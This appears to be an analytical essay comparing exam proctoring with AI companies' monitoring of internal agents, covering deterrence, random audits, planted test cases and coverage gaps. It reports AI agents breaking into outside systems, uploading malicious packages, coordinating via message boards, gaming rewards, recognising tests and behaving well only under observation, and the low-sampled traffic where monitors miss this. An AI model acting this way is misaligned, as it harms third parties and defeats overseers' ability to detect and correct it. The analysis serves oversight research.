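The average score at Brown University fell 47 points from the take-home midterm to the proctored final, a far larger gap than in any of these studies. The midterm was closed-book, but students took it on their honour and had 11 hours for a test designed to take two. The final was three hours long and counted for much more of the grade if the professor voided the midterm. Because so much changed at once, it's impossible to tell from the averages alone how much of the drop was due to cheating.

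Topaz and Bahl therefore checked whether the students who did well on one exam also did well on the other. A harder final or a tense exam room should lower most scores by similar amounts and largely preserve the ranking. When they simulated explanations like these, the two sets of scores had a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. In the real class, the correlation was 0.06, and individual changes ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 100.

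To check whether chance could explain this, they repeatedly shuffled the final scores among the students and compared the real pairing with the random ones. They detected no association between a student's two scores, although the test had a more than 90% chance of detecting one as strong as the innocent explanations predict.

This is good evidence that the midterm and the final did not measure the same thing, but the scores can't show whether cheating was the reason, how many students used AI, or which ones did. There is more direct evidence of AI use: many students proved one result with the same convoluted argument, which ChatGPT also produced when the professor gave it the questions.

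The announcement of the in-person final may itself have been a deterrent. Afterwards, 18 of the 86 students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. About 22 of these 27 had perfect midterm scores. Some of them may have left because they couldn't repeat their results under supervision. But the course usually has about 30 students, so the take-home format had probably also attracted people who preferred not to take exams in person.

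### Proctoring as a placebo

Bergmans and colleagues compare online proctoring to a placebo, which helps because people believe it works or might work. The comparison isn't quite fair. Students probably avoid the crudest methods because the software would catch them. For technical cheating, though, any deterrence has to come from a mistaken belief that the software can detect it.

Such a belief can weaken with experience. Suppose a student thinks it equally likely that the software catches half of all cheaters and that it catches only 2%. The perceived chance of getting caught is then 26%, well above the 5% needed to deter in the earlier example. If the student cheats once anyway, perhaps out of desperation, and is not caught, the perceived chance falls to 18%. After five undetected attempts it is below 4%, and the software no longer deters this student.

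Students who never cheat can't tell from their own exams whether the software works, because nothing happens to them either way. But they can find out from friends or the news. If a university's instructors leave most flags unread, deterrence depends on students not finding out.

How quickly deterrence fades in practice is less clear. In Vazquez and Chiang's experiment, the gap with web-based proctoring fell from 5% to 0.8% between the first and second exams, while the gap with live proctors didn't shrink. This is consistent with students learning that the web-based proctor was less of a threat, but two exams are too few to show a trend. In surveys by Hutchinson and colleagues, by contrast, belief in deterrence had not changed significantly by 2024.

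Deterrence also works least well on the people who are hardest to detect. Bergmans and colleagues point out that some students like risk, are confident in their technical abilities, or will treat the software as a challenge.

Successful deterrence makes the detection record look worse. Suppose 20% of students would cheat without proctoring, and proctoring deters four-fifths of them, so only 4% cheat. With a likelihood ratio of 8, the precision of the flags falls from 67% to 25%. It probably falls further, because the remaining cheaters are the confident ones. A school that upholds very few cases therefore can't tell from its case records whether proctoring deterred nearly all would-be cheaters or missed nearly all the cheating.

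Even if the software deters cheating, a school may be able to do so without it. In the experiment by Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, a typed warning halved measured cheating without filming students at home or producing false flags. Bergmans and colleagues suggest having a person watch a small group live without recording, which they expect would deter cheating about as well as the software. The case for the software depends on how much more cheating it deters than these alternatives, which none of the score comparisons measured.

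### A model that expects monitoring

Deterrence could also affect AI models, though not necessarily through anything like fear. If training penalises bad behaviour only when a check detects it, a model may learn to behave well only when there are signs of a check. A model might also reason that its developer would retrain it or shut it down if it misbehaved under observation. In both cases, the model would behave better when it expected monitoring. Other models might behave well whether or not they expected it.

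The two models may be equally safe to use while monitoring is in place. The difference matters for tests, because a test is a kind of monitoring. AI developers and outside researchers have published evidence that models sometimes recognise tests, including written reasoning that describes a scenario as looking artificial.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tasks when it sees no sign of monitoring and never when it does. A developer gives it 100 test tasks and finds no misbehaviour. A model that behaves well regardless would always produce this result, so the likelihood ratio in its favour depends on how often the other model would produce it too:

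| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of 100 clean results | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 5 billion | about 5 billion |
| 90% | 13% | 7.5 |
| All | 100% | 1 |

If the model never recognises a test, 100 clean results practically rule out the bad behaviour. If it recognises 90% of them, they are about as informative as a single flag from the exam monitor with a likelihood ratio of 8. If it recognises all of them, even a million clean results reveal nothing about what it does when it expects no monitoring. (The middle row assumes that the model recognises each test independently. If all the tests share the same giveaway, the evidence is weaker.)

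A developer can try a version of the proctored and unproctored exam comparison by telling the model in some tests that nobody will check its work. If the model behaves worse in those tests, its good behaviour depends at least partly on expecting monitoring. But if it behaves equally well with and without that message, it may have recognised both situations as tests, just as equal exam scores may mean that students cheated in both groups.

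The developer's two aims also conflict. Deterring misbehaviour in real use is easier if the model thinks someone could be watching at any time. But to find out how the model behaves unwatched, the developer needs it to believe, during at least some tests, that nobody is watching.

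## How to measure the whole pipeline

The number of flags that reviewers uphold is easy to count but shows very little about how well a pipeline works, because nobody checks the unflagged cases. If a school upholds 40 flags one year and 20 the next, its records can't show whether fewer students cheated or the software got worse at flagging cheating.

Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, when it searched for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates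 AI models, and found a fourth incident in it. Reviewing the first scan's results more carefully would not have revealed that incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A school or company can find out what its pipeline misses by having reviewers check a random sample of unflagged cases, or by planting known violations and counting how many the pipeline catches.

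### Random audits

If a share p of unflagged cases are violations and a reviewer checks n unflagged cases at random, the chance of finding no violations is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So a reviewer who checks n cases and finds none can be 95% confident that the violation rate among unflagged cases is below about 3/n. The review times below assume ProctorU's 3.6 minutes per recording.

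| Audits without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 6 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 180 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 180,000 hours (almost 90 years of full-time work) |

Even a small audit of unflagged exam sessions can be very informative. In the exam with 1,000 sessions, the software flagged 40 cheaters, but the 865 unflagged sessions could include 10 more or 360. If there were 360, auditing ten unflagged sessions at random would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If an audit of 100 random unflagged sessions found no cheating, that would limit the missed cheaters to about 26, so the software would have flagged at least 40 of about 66 cheaters, or about 61%.

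If reviewers recognise only half of the cheating they see, the upper limit doubles to 6/n. An audit can't put any limit on cheating that leaves no trace in the recording.

A school could save time by auditing mainly the sessions just below the flag threshold, where missed cheaters are probably most common. Some of the sample should also come from near the bottom of the list, because one of the Twente cheaters was there.

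Audits become impractical when violations are very rare. In the earlier example with 10 million transcripts, the monitor flagged nine of the ten harmful ones. An audit of 3,000 unflagged transcripts would have about a 0.03% chance of including the tenth, and an audit of 3 million would have only a 30% chance.

A rate of one in a million may also be too high for a large AI company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that the company's offline monitoring covers 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. At that volume, three million clean audits would still be compatible with 50 to 100 harmful transcripts a week.

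Anthropic has argued that human review of traffic its classifiers didn't flag raises privacy concerns and is impractical at the scale of modern AI services. The privacy objection seems weaker for a company's own agents than for its customers' conversations. It also applies to exams, since an honest student may not want a stranger to watch an hour of video from their bedroom just to test the software.

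### Planted cases

For very rare harms, planting test cases takes far less work than sampling real transcripts. If a company plants 60 harmful transcripts and its pipeline catches them all, the pipeline probably misses fewer than 5% of violations like those (3/60). This is true even if real violations occur only once in ten million transcripts, because the company doesn't need to find real ones by sampling.

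Planted cases can also show where a pipeline loses violations. Suppose a university pays 100 volunteers to cheat in ordinary exams without telling the instructors. The software flags 80 of them, the instructors open 40 of those flags, and they uphold 30. The end-to-end detection rate is 30%, give or take about 9 percentage points. Unopened flags account for 40 of the 70 misses, so the university should fix those before it buys better software. (It would also have to stop the planted cases before any volunteer ended up with a misconduct record.)

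With a measured detection rate, the number of upheld cases can be used to estimate how many people cheated. The State Bar of California upheld 47 violations. If its pipeline caught half of all violators, there were about 94, and if it caught 5%, there were about 940. The State Bar could have distinguished between these two possibilities by planting a few dozen cheaters in the exam, provided they behaved like real ones.

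### Fake weapons at airports

Airports have much more experience with planted cases than universities do. In threat image projection, software inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Many airports use it to measure how well security officers detect threats, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. It also gives officers practice and feedback, which matters because people tend to miss rare targets.

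Judging individual officers this way takes a lot of data. An officer who spots 16 of 20 planted items has a hit rate of 80%, but the officer's true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling enough results for a statistical analysis and using a large library of images that represent the items officers are supposed to find. The angle of the item and the clutter in the bag also affect the difficulty, so an officer who happens to get harder images will look worse.

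Threat image projection tests only the person looking at the screen. Covert tests cover more of the checkpoint, because inspectors pose as passengers and try to carry forbidden items through it. An item might get through because the scanner doesn't show it, an officer overlooks it, or the procedures don't call for a search.

In the United States, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests the airport screening run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). IFSEC Global reports a 95% failure rate in a 2015 investigation. For the 2017 tests, International Airport Review's *'Disturbing' TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cites an estimate of around 80% from an unnamed source who spoke to ABC News. The official summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), gives no rate but confirms that inspectors found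 weaknesses in the equipment and in the officers' performance.

The inspectors don't appear to have made the tests unreasonably hard. John Pistole, then the TSA's administrator, did tell lawmakers in 2013 that testers in the agency's own covert tests knew its protocols exactly and could conceal items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could, as Good Morning America recounts. But the testers in 2017 were secretaries and administrative workers, according to the source in Security Sales & Integration's *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*. If that is right, expert knowledge can't explain the failures that year. The TSA's own tests also produced results similar to those of the inspector general's earlier round, as the inspector general said in Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

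Covert tests also helped explain the failures. After a round of tests at eight airports in 2015, investigators blamed the technology, human error and the TSA's procedures. The inspector general, John Roth, said they had found "layers of security simply missing" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2015). Investigators could not have learned this from a record of the weapons that officers had confiscated.

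It is less clear whether screening improved between 2015 and 2017. The failure rate seems to have fallen from 95% to about 80%, but easier tests could also explain the drop, and the details are classified. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a public report from the US Congress's audit agency, also leaves out the results. It does report that the TSA found deficiencies in its own covert testing process in 2015, so the tests need checking too.

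In exam proctoring, inserting a staged recording into an instructor's queue would be like threat image projection, because it tests only the instructor. Having a volunteer cheat in a real exam, as at Polk State, is more like a covert test, because it can also show that the camera misses evidence of the cheating.

### When planted cases mislead

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected threat images look artificial, which could make the method less effective. An officer who has learned to spot badly blended images may score well without being any better at finding a real weapon. Pistillo and colleagues expect tests of this kind to generally overstate detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect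 they are being tested.

A school or company could check whether reviewers can recognize planted cases by asking them to guess which of the cases they have seen were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the measured detection rate is probably too high.

It is harder to check whether the planted cases resemble real violations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of planted attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. A company that reported only the most favourable test would give a miss rate more than 100 times lower than the least favourable test showed. If real violations are unknown or very rare, nobody can tell which test is closest to them.

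Planted cases cover only the violations that testers have thought of. Random audits can help a little, because an audit that finds even one unexpected violation gives testers a new pattern to plant.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported breast screening measured almost everything that proctoring studies leave out. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI-supported group, the AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and also helped them detect cancers.

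The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, or 100% minus the false positive rate. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the published rates and group sizes of about 53,000 women.

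| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening | about 340 | about 260 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The AI-supported group had no more false alarms than the group without AI support.

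The trial doesn't establish whether AI-supported screening changes the rate of missed cancers. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported process was not more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did. Some coverage makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. ecancer reports that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, while the headline of AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* suggests an increase.

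The pipeline worked even though most of its alarms were false. With a specificity of 98.5%, about 790 healthy women in the AI group had a false alarm, so only about 30% of the positive results were correct, the same precision as in the exam with 1,000 sessions. A false alarm in breast screening is frightening, but further examination can usually settle the question. A student who is falsely flagged may have no comparable way to prove that the flag is wrong.

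### What proctoring lacks

The most important advantage of the Swedish trial is that missed cancers often become visible later. A tumour that a radiologist overlooks may grow until a doctor diagnoses it, so researchers can count misses by waiting two years. When a student cheats without getting caught, the university gets no later evidence that the grade was undeserved.

Even the Swedish count of misses is incomplete. Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers, but the estimates above add up to about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Chance may explain part of this gap. The rest is probably due to cancers in the standard group that neither the radiologists nor the follow-up found. Some of these would have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. If the standard group also had 420 cancers, its sensitivity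 was about 62%, not 73.8%.

The random control group is easier to copy. For example, a university could randomly assign exam sessions to instructor review or departmental review and plant the same number of cheaters in each group to see which arrangement catches more of them. Without planted cases, the university could compare only scores or upheld cases, which are both flawed measures.

The Swedish trial also relied on radiologists, who read mammograms for a living, while most lecturers have little practice judging exam recordings. At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram, regardless of the AI system's assessment, whereas usually nobody reviews an unflagged exam session. The 44% reduction in workload implies that about one mammogram in eight got a second reader.

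Finally, a university would have to repeat its tests regularly and change the planted cases as cheating changes, because students adapt to avoid detection. Tumours don't, so a sensitivity measured in 2022 should still be roughly right a few years later if the equipment and the patients stay the same.

### What AI companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic already test the offline monitoring of their internal agents with planted cases, which GovAI calls synthetic attacks. These are made-up transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer didn't intend) might take. GovAI concluded in 2026 that outsiders still couldn't judge how well either company's whole pipeline works.

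Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags the synthetic attacks, but not how many of them reach a person. This omission matters because people read so few of the flagged transcripts. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, as Pistillo and colleagues note. In February the figures were about 10,000 and 20, or one in 500. If the two counts are comparable, flags have increased tenfold while human reading has increased two and a half times. The filters and summaries in between may pick out the right 50, but a high flag rate on synthetic attacks doesn't show that they do.

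OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. If employees notice one violation in ten, a monitor that catches exactly those has a sensitivity of 10%, and one that also catches half of the others has a sensitivity of 55%, but both would get a perfect score in OpenAI's comparison.

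Anthropic has published a similar comparison for a different problem, customers who misuse its models. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a model assesses the safety of its own conversations. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement between two monitors. If the stronger classifier catches half of all misuse, the model's own sensitivity could be anywhere from 39% to 89%, depending on how much of the other half it catches. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so it does catch some of what the classifier misses.

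### GovAI's five recommendations

GovAI wants companies to publish four numbers and to make their synthetic attacks realistic. The first three numbers are the share of AI output the company monitors in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. Multiplying the three gives the company's version of the end-to-end detection rate. If a company monitors 90% of its agents' work, 60% of the attacks reach reviewers, and reviewers escalate 70% of those, the pipeline catches about 38% of attacks.

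The fourth number is the time between an attack and its detection. A pipeline that detects every attack, but only after a month, may be good enough for studying a model's behaviour but useless for stopping a break-in. The table, based mostly on Pistillo and colleagues, shows how much of this information the two companies had published by November 2026.

| Recommendation | Adopted? |
|---|---|
| Report the share of output monitored, by type of deployment | Partly: both describe broad coverage, but without a full breakdown |
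| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | No |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | No |
| Report the time from attack to detection | Partly: Anthropic gives typical review times, and OpenAI gives times for a single incident |
| Make synthetic attacks realistic | Unclear: nobody has a good way to verify this |

Anthropic's assessment covers its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors its frontier models in "most" deployment settings. These statements are useful but don't show what share of the riskiest work is unmonitored.

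Both missing numbers concern the later part of the pipeline. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on evaluating its offline monitoring, but the company acknowledges that it did not extensively test the summarising and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test automated monitors at both companies. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review the flags.

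Anthropic says people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days early in a deployment. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped.

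A company could measure the pipeline's speed by planting attacks and reporting the share it catches within an hour, a day and a week, counting missed attacks as failures. An average detection time would be too optimistic because it leaves out attacks that nobody notices, and one fast response doesn't show how fast the pipeline usually is.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend a very similar test, planting flaws throughout a company's AI activity and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. They also want companies to report how long review and repair take, because a surge of flags could overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would take almost two years to read 5,000 flagged transcripts from a single incident, though a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

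Companies may have good reason to keep some results private, as the US government does with its airport results, because detailed miss rates could help someone avoid detection. But an outside evaluator could check the full results and publish only a summary. METR's recent review of Anthropic's pipeline did not go that far. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

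Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside the companies instead. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that these evaluators test specific claims, including that monitors cover all internal deployments and would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. Apollo would presumably do some of this work itself, and it has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. If the pilot follows planted cases through to the human reviewers, it could produce the two numbers that neither company has published.

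## Where the comparison with AI monitoring holds and where it breaks

The argument that AI monitoring will probably fail in ways similar to exam proctoring is that both leave a few people to judge what software has flagged, and that this structure causes proctoring's failures. AI monitoring also has to find rare violations, and the models it watches may adapt to it as students do to proctoring.

The two pipelines share that structure, but the claim that it caused proctoring's failures is much weaker. Swedish breast screening also had software sort the cases and people judge them, and it worked well although most of its alarms were false. At the University of Iowa, departmental staff reviewed most of their Proctorio alerts, while instructors using the same software left most of theirs unread. The remote LSAT had live proctors, but its organisers still withdrew it over security concerns.

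Most of the recorded failures of exam proctoring happen because glances and noises are weak evidence of cheating, some cheating leaves no trace in the recording, and busy lecturers leave flags unread. A flag-then-review structure makes these failures possible but not inevitable, so whether an AI company should expect them depends on which of these causes it shares.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

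In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, reads the whole transcript of what the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). The monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The agents it caught misbehaving were mostly too quick to work around restrictions that blocked their tasks.

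SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of transcripts in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate alert, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming.

If there were 30 million transcripts, one in 30,000 set off a moderate alert, whereas the software at the California bar exam flagged more than one person in three. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read every one properly. But a monitor that misses a lot also produces few alerts, and the published figures don't include the staff tests that failed to set one off. The absence of top-level alerts also limits the possible rate of scheming only if the monitor can recognise it. If it recognises half of all scheming, 30 million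 transcripts without a top-level alert put the rate below about one in five million.

Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during evaluations on which OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run. The 99.9% figure was a share of internal coding traffic, and OpenAI concedes that its monitoring had focused on coding rather than research workloads. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation.

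Anthropic's coverage is more uneven. The blogger's summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the company's two offline monitors check:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from common agent tools | Output only | 100% |
| Other outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
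| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02% |

Agents take many actions per task, so even a 25% sample includes part of most long transcripts, but a 0.2% sample does not. According to the blogger, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If that is right, the incidents resemble cheating outside the camera's view more than cheating the software failed to recognise.

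Anthropic's risk update of April 2026 also reports a very small test of what happens after the monitor flags something. Staff planted five transcripts in a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. With only five cases, the true share it would surface could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not run a similar test for its other monitor, and it regularly changes the filters without checking whether they now discard more real cases. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the pipeline and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

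### Rare violations and few readers

Violations do seem to be much rarer than in exams. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rates that the company's offline monitoring found. Fewer than one output in 10,000 circumvented a restriction, and fewer than one in 500,000 was clearly dishonest. Anthropic's output-only monitor flagged 1.2% of traffic. If these figures describe the same traffic, at most one flag in 120 was about a circumvented restriction, and at most one in 6,000 was about clear dishonesty. (The monitor can report only what it found, so the true rates may be higher.)

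A monitor that can interpret transcripts makes up for some of this. Anthropic's fuller monitor flags about 1% of ordinary traffic. If it catches 90% of serious violations, as it roughly does on many planted cases, its likelihood ratio is 90, compared with a rough estimate of a little under 2 for Respondus Monitor at Louisville. Anthropic's second stage then discards 95% of the flags. If it keeps four in five real cases, its likelihood ratio is 16. Together, the two stages multiply the odds of a real violation by 1,440, provided their errors are independent. At the hypothetical exam's 5% base rate, almost 99% of the surviving flags would be correct, but with one serious violation per million transcripts, only about one in 700 would be.

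AI monitors mostly avoid the weak signals that make exam flags unreliable, but the worst violations are so rare that much of this advantage is lost. For lesser misbehaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts, the same two steps would leave hardly any false flags.

Reviewers are scarce too, though perhaps less so at OpenAI, if seven moderate alerts a day is the whole load. The clearest evidence that a shortage of reviewers causes problems comes from a different pipeline at Anthropic, which checks the practice tasks (called environments) used to train its models. Software flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to judge each one. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

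This looks a lot like dismissing exam flags by habit, although Anthropic doesn't explain why the reviewers got it wrong. The rarity of real problems is unlikely to be the reason, because the company found problems in more than 10% of its environments when it froze them for about a month to repair them. Workload seems a better explanation, or perhaps the reviewers wanted to keep training on schedule.

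Security analysts, whose job is reading alerts, may be a closer comparison than lecturers. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) point out in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of people working in security operations centres report burnout. If this comparison holds, making review somebody's full-time job, which helped so much at Iowa, may help less when alerts are constant.

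### Can a model adapt as students do?

Students adapt to proctoring software by trying things out and telling their friends. A model could in principle do something similar by reasoning about the monitor while working, but current models seem bad at this. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which reasoning models almost universally failed to steer their own chain of thought. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, they did not mention the ones the company already knew about.

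Training could have the same effect without the model intending it. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent, the model's reasoning may come to look innocent whatever the model does. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid this, but both have found that they did it by accident in some training runs. OpenAI did not find the affected models clearly harder to monitor, but it expects that enough pressure of this kind would make models harder to monitor.

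For now, monitored models probably adapt less than students do. That could change quickly, because a new model arrives every few months and the developer can't assume that last year's detection rate still applies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary of its study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. A plausible motive doesn't show that any model has acted on it, but a company can't assume its agents are indifferent to monitoring.

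### What a transcript offers that a webcam doesn't

Reviewers at Twente couldn't see below a student's chest, but an AI agent does nearly all its work through text and commands, so a log can in principle contain everything it did. The company can also recheck the log later with a better monitor, whereas a university can't recover what the camera missed.

In practice the logs are incomplete. The blogger describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, though the company neither logged nor monitored that employee's use of AI. The agent started sub-agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't check because there is no monitoring record.

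The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger gap. For 11 months, the classifiers that should stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with outside contractors. According to the blogger, the setting that turned them off also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. But Anthropic had kept transcripts and later ran another classifier over them. It flagged 62 transcripts, not counting deliberate tests, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. A school with such a gap in its exam recordings would have no footage to review.

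Companies that only use AI agents may not have this advantage. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check the identities and credit histories of new clients. Storing every step of that work becomes too expensive to be practical, and the data is spread across several firms that don't share it.

AI developers can also repeat an event with changes, which nobody can do with a student. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, an internal research model broke into other people's accounts, then stopped as soon as it realised they were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it carried on attacking in most of the reruns. The company concluded that the model may have stopped by luck, though the original transcript is fairly reassuring on its own. In another incident, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Claude Opus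 4.7 much less likely to go through with it.

A more important advantage, I think, is that thousands of agents can be copies of one model, so catching one reveals something about all of them, whereas catching one student cheating reveals almost nothing about the rest of the class. If a model attempts sabotage 100 times and the pipeline catches only 5% of attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Anthropic's August report relies partly on this reasoning. A company that investigates what it catches might therefore need a much lower detection rate than a university would.

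The calculation assumes that each attempt has its own chance of detection. If all 100 are in traffic that the company samples at 0.2%, even a monitor that flags 90% of the attempts it reads has only about a 16% chance of flagging at least one. If the monitor can't recognise this kind of sabotage, it will miss all 100, and one attempt may be enough to do the damage.

Finally, no innocent person loses a degree when a monitor flags an agent by mistake. This removes the main reason for a strict burden of proof, so the company can act on weak evidence, as in the earlier example where a 5% chance of a break-in justified pausing a test. The same isn't true when the company monitors its customers, who can lose their accounts or be visited by the police. Even with agents, false flags take up somebody's time, and Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed flagged environments even though nobody was accused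 of anything.

### Faster, and with more to lose

A sixty-minute exam ends before anyone reviews it, and little happens in the meantime, but AI agents can keep working while they wait for review. The evaluation runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. When people at Anthropic read transcripts, they usually do so within a week, so their review would have come after the run was over. At Hugging Face, the agents found working credentials on 10 July and were running commands on the company's servers the next day.

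Some of this damage is reversible. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that training was teaching Mythos Preview to game its rewards, and went back to a version from three days earlier. But reviewing the transcript later can't undo what Claude Mythos 5 did during an evaluation. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

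The actual delays were much longer than a week. Members of Congress complained that the earliest incident Anthropic had told them about went undetected for roughly three months, and that the company did not begin checking its evaluations until two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Anthropic has since found an incident from January that it had missed for about seven months. It had mostly reviewed only samples of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs ended. For these runs, incomplete coverage was a more basic problem than the quality of the monitor or the reviewers.

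Agents can also pass information to one another far faster than students can. At OpenAI, agents used their improvised message board to tell one another how to reach the internet. Each discovery became available to every agent that found the board, often within the same evaluation, whereas a student who gets away with cheating might tell a few friends before the next exam.

The agents passed on goals as well as methods. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then took a message from another agent as permission and went ahead. Others read the same board and refused to take part. A monitor that checks one transcript at a time may miss the link between agents, because one transcript may show only an agent reading a note and another only an agent following an instruction. Anthropic gives a similar reason for wanting to keep customers' data for 30 days, since requests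 that look harmless separately can add up to an attack. Exam software compares students with their classmates, which Proctorio uses to look for collusion, and an AI company would need a similar way to connect transcripts.

When proctoring software misses a cheater, the result is usually one undeserved grade. A missed AI agent can harm people who never agreed to the test. Axios reported, for example, that OpenAI's agents also entered the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. An agent with enough access may also be able to switch off the monitoring, which would lead to further misses, whereas a student who beats the software in one exam doesn't disable it for the next. Anthropic admits that its internal setup offers agents simple ways to switch off monitoring.

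These differences are reasons to block actions rather than review them later, at least in dangerous settings. They are also reasons to monitor some agents more closely than others. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring an agent that checks loan applications much more closely than one that summarises meetings. That is sensible if somebody knows where the danger is. OpenAI and Anthropic had both concentrated their monitoring on coding agents, where they expected trouble, but their worst incidents happened in evaluations.

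### Can another AI model replace the tired reviewer?

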